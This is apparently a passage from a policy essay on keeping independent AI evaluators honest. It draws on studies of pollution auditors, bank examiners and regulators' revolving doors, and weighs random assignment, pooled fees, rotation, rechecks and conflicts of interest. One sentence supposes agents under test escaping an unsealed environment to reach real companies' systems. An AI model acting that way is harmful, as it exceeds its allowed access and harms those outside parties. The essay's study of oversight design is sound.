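The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, and could switch to another the next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a different system in 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator.

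The researchers selected about half the plants at random and left the others under the usual rules. For the selected plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff then returned to some plants without warning the auditor and measured the pollution again. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual rules, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. They reported only 7 per cent of plants as over the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest auditors.

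The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to fear the regulator. Honest audits probably reduced pollution only because the regulator could punish a plant that failed. AI evaluators who report to the public or to a company's own board have no regulator to punish a developer that fails.

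In the earlier formula, random assignment and central payment reduce q, because auditors no longer lose business by reporting honestly, and the repeat measurements raise r. The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. The central fee was also above the market price, so some auditors may have done better work simply because they could afford to.

Pollution is also easier to audit than AI. A second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, whereas most AI risks have no agreed limit. A second inspector can still rerun a test on a saved copy of a model. But if an embedded evaluator reports that employees seemed afraid to raise safety concerns, a second team may hear something different because the employees have become more careful about what they say.

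### Examiners inside banks

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The banks don't pay these examiners, so their record shows how close contact alone can affect independence. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had failed to prevent the financial crisis. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) drew on interviews with about two dozen New York Fed officials.

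Interviewees told Beim that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, which made them slower to look for problems and weaker in following them up. One said that capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Many also feared contradicting their bosses, and seeking consensus could weaken a finding until little of it was left. These are recollections from a small group after a disaster, and Beim did not compare them with supervisors who worked at a distance. Friendship with bankers also does not explain all the deference, since an examiner with a timid boss might have achieved no more at a bank where he knew nobody.

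Hirtle and colleagues found that close supervision made banks safer, so Beim's findings don't show that it is useless. But their comparison left out the very largest banks, which the New York supervisors found hardest to confront.

Another worry is that examiners go easy on a bank because they hope to work there. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation*, used public CVs to trace the careers of a large number of American bank regulators. They found that more regulators left for banks when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, one might expect more to leave when enforcement was weak. The finding fits better with banks hiring people for their knowledge of the rules, which is worth more when regulators enforce those rules strictly.

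The study compares flows of workers with enforcement across states, and doesn't show how each examiner treated a future employer, so it can't rule out individual favours. It did find that regulators, particularly the better educated ones, were staying for shorter periods. For AI, losing skilled evaluators to the developers may be a more common problem than corruption. People also move from developers to evaluators. An Anthropic employee recently joined METR, and probably brought knowledge of the company that METR could have acquired only slowly from outside.

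### Which safeguards work with three clients

Random assignment works with three developers, or even one, if there are several evaluators to choose from. An evaluator's chance of getting the next job then doesn't depend on whether the developer liked its last report. Random assignment can't help if only one evaluator is qualified, which might be the case at first if access like METR's at Anthropic became the legal standard. A developer could still favour a lenient evaluator by answering its questions faster, so a law would need to set the same minimum access for every evaluator.

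Pooled fees are more sensitive to the number of developers. Suppose evaluation costs $60 million a year. If sixty developers contribute equally, each pays $1 million, and none can do much harm by withdrawing. If three developers split the cost in proportion to revenue, and one earns half the total revenue, that company pays $30 million. In a voluntary scheme, it could demand concessions in return for staying. FINRA's funding is secure because it has more than 3,000 member firms and the law requires brokers to join. An AI body that copied only its fee system would have neither protection. A compulsory levy would work with three developers because none could withhold the money.

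Rotation works with three developers too, but it wastes expertise. Suppose a team of six needs four months, or 2 staff-years of work, to learn how a developer operates. The team spends a third of its time learning if it moves every year, and a ninth if it moves every three years. At that rate, Apollo's four-month pilot would be spent entirely on learning, though its narrow questions should need less preparation. Beim's interviewee saw capture after three weeks, and rotation fast enough to prevent that would leave no time for useful work. Rotation can limit how long a captured team stays, but it also moves people who know one developer's secrets to a direct rival. With fifty developers in different businesses, it would be easier to choose a next posting where those secrets had little value.

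Rechecks are possible even with few clients, and the formula suggests doing more of them in that case, at least while developers still choose their auditors. A second team could rerun a sample of tests on saved models or look through the same logs for problems that the first team missed. This requires preserving the evidence, finding a second team that doesn't depend on the first for work, and letting more people see the developer's secrets.

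Having several regulators can help even when there is only one company to oversee. Many American state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed timetable. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. A bank's condition doesn't depend on who examines it, so at least one group was misjudging the risk or applying a different standard. The difference came partly from how much weight examiners gave to the local economy, and the study found no sign that revolving doors caused it. A frontier developer that faced evaluators from Washington, California and the EU would also find it harder to rely on one friendly office. But it would spend more time answering the same questions, and each regulator might assume that another had checked something.

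Publishing findings works with any number of developers and makes the other safeguards easier to check, but the terms of publication matter a great deal. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post. METR's October terms with Anthropic are much better because METR can publish over the company's objection and complain about redactions. A stronger arrangement would send the unredacted report to a regulator, which could judge whether the redactions were fair.

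### Few evaluators, and close ties

The proposals often assume a wider choice of auditors than exists today. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed its outside testers as the American and British government institutes and three independent organisations (METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs). Two of those three are also among the four it chose for its November 2026 pilots. METR is now working inside both OpenAI and Anthropic.

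Having too few evaluators creates problems similar to having too few developers. If a regulator found that METR had done poor work, withdrawing its licence might leave two frontier developers without their main evaluator. Developers could also face long waits for an assessment. Amuse on X therefore wants Congress to require published waiting times and to consider letting developers take valid evidence from one assessor to another. Letting them transfer evidence would make it easier to leave a slow or unfair assessor, but it would also make it easier to leave a strict one.

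Like a shared monitor, a shared evaluator can make the same mistake for every developer it serves. If several developers bought cybersecurity tests from one contractor that failed to seal off its test environment from the internet, agents from all of them might reach real companies' systems. A shared evaluator should be good at noticing when two developers have the same problem, but its confidentiality rules may make this harder. METR (2026) reports that it limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to developers and models by codename. This helps developers trust METR with secrets, but it also makes it harder for a researcher who finds a flaw at one company to ask a colleague whether another company has it.

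People in the field also have close personal ties. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics also point to ties with effective altruism, a movement that has funded and staffed much of AI safety research. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says that he joined after the investigation ended and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers.

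In a field this small, a rule against using anyone with a friend, spouse or former colleague at a developer might exclude most of the people who can do the work. Disclosure and reassignment seem more practical. For example, after Christiano joined the board, the investigator could have kept working on other companies while somebody else handled OpenAI.

Donors can influence an evaluator too. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't have to depend on developers' fees. But a donor who believes AI is extremely dangerous may prefer to fund evaluators who look for catastrophes, and a donor with shares in a developer may prefer those who don't. Either can exert influence by choosing whom to fund, without asking for a particular result. An evaluator funded by a compulsory levy would be less exposed to both, but the officials who distributed the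 money would gain influence.

Capture may also happen through the standards for evaluators. In May 2026, OpenAI published a playbook for trustworthy outside evaluations, which it hoped would inform emerging standards. Anthropic has set out four conditions that an evaluator should meet, including financial independence and freedom to publish. Both companies know a great deal about testing models, but a developer that helps define who counts as a qualified evaluator could favour methods that its own models pass, or credentials that only its usual evaluators hold.

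In September the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warned in a paper about capture and "regulatory moats". It also said that industry proposals focus on catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the paper and used to be a responsible-AI lead at Meta, argues that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools to support them.

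Large consultancies could make the field less concentrated. Accenture already works with Anthropic as an evaluator, and Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Both have many other customers, so they could survive losing a developer's business. But they might also want to sell developers other services. Andersen earned slightly more from consulting for Enron in 2000 than from auditing it, and American law has since banned accounting firms from selling most such services to companies they audit. A similar ban for AI evaluators would be simple to write, but with only five developers to sell to, some consultancies might give up auditing because the other services were worth more.
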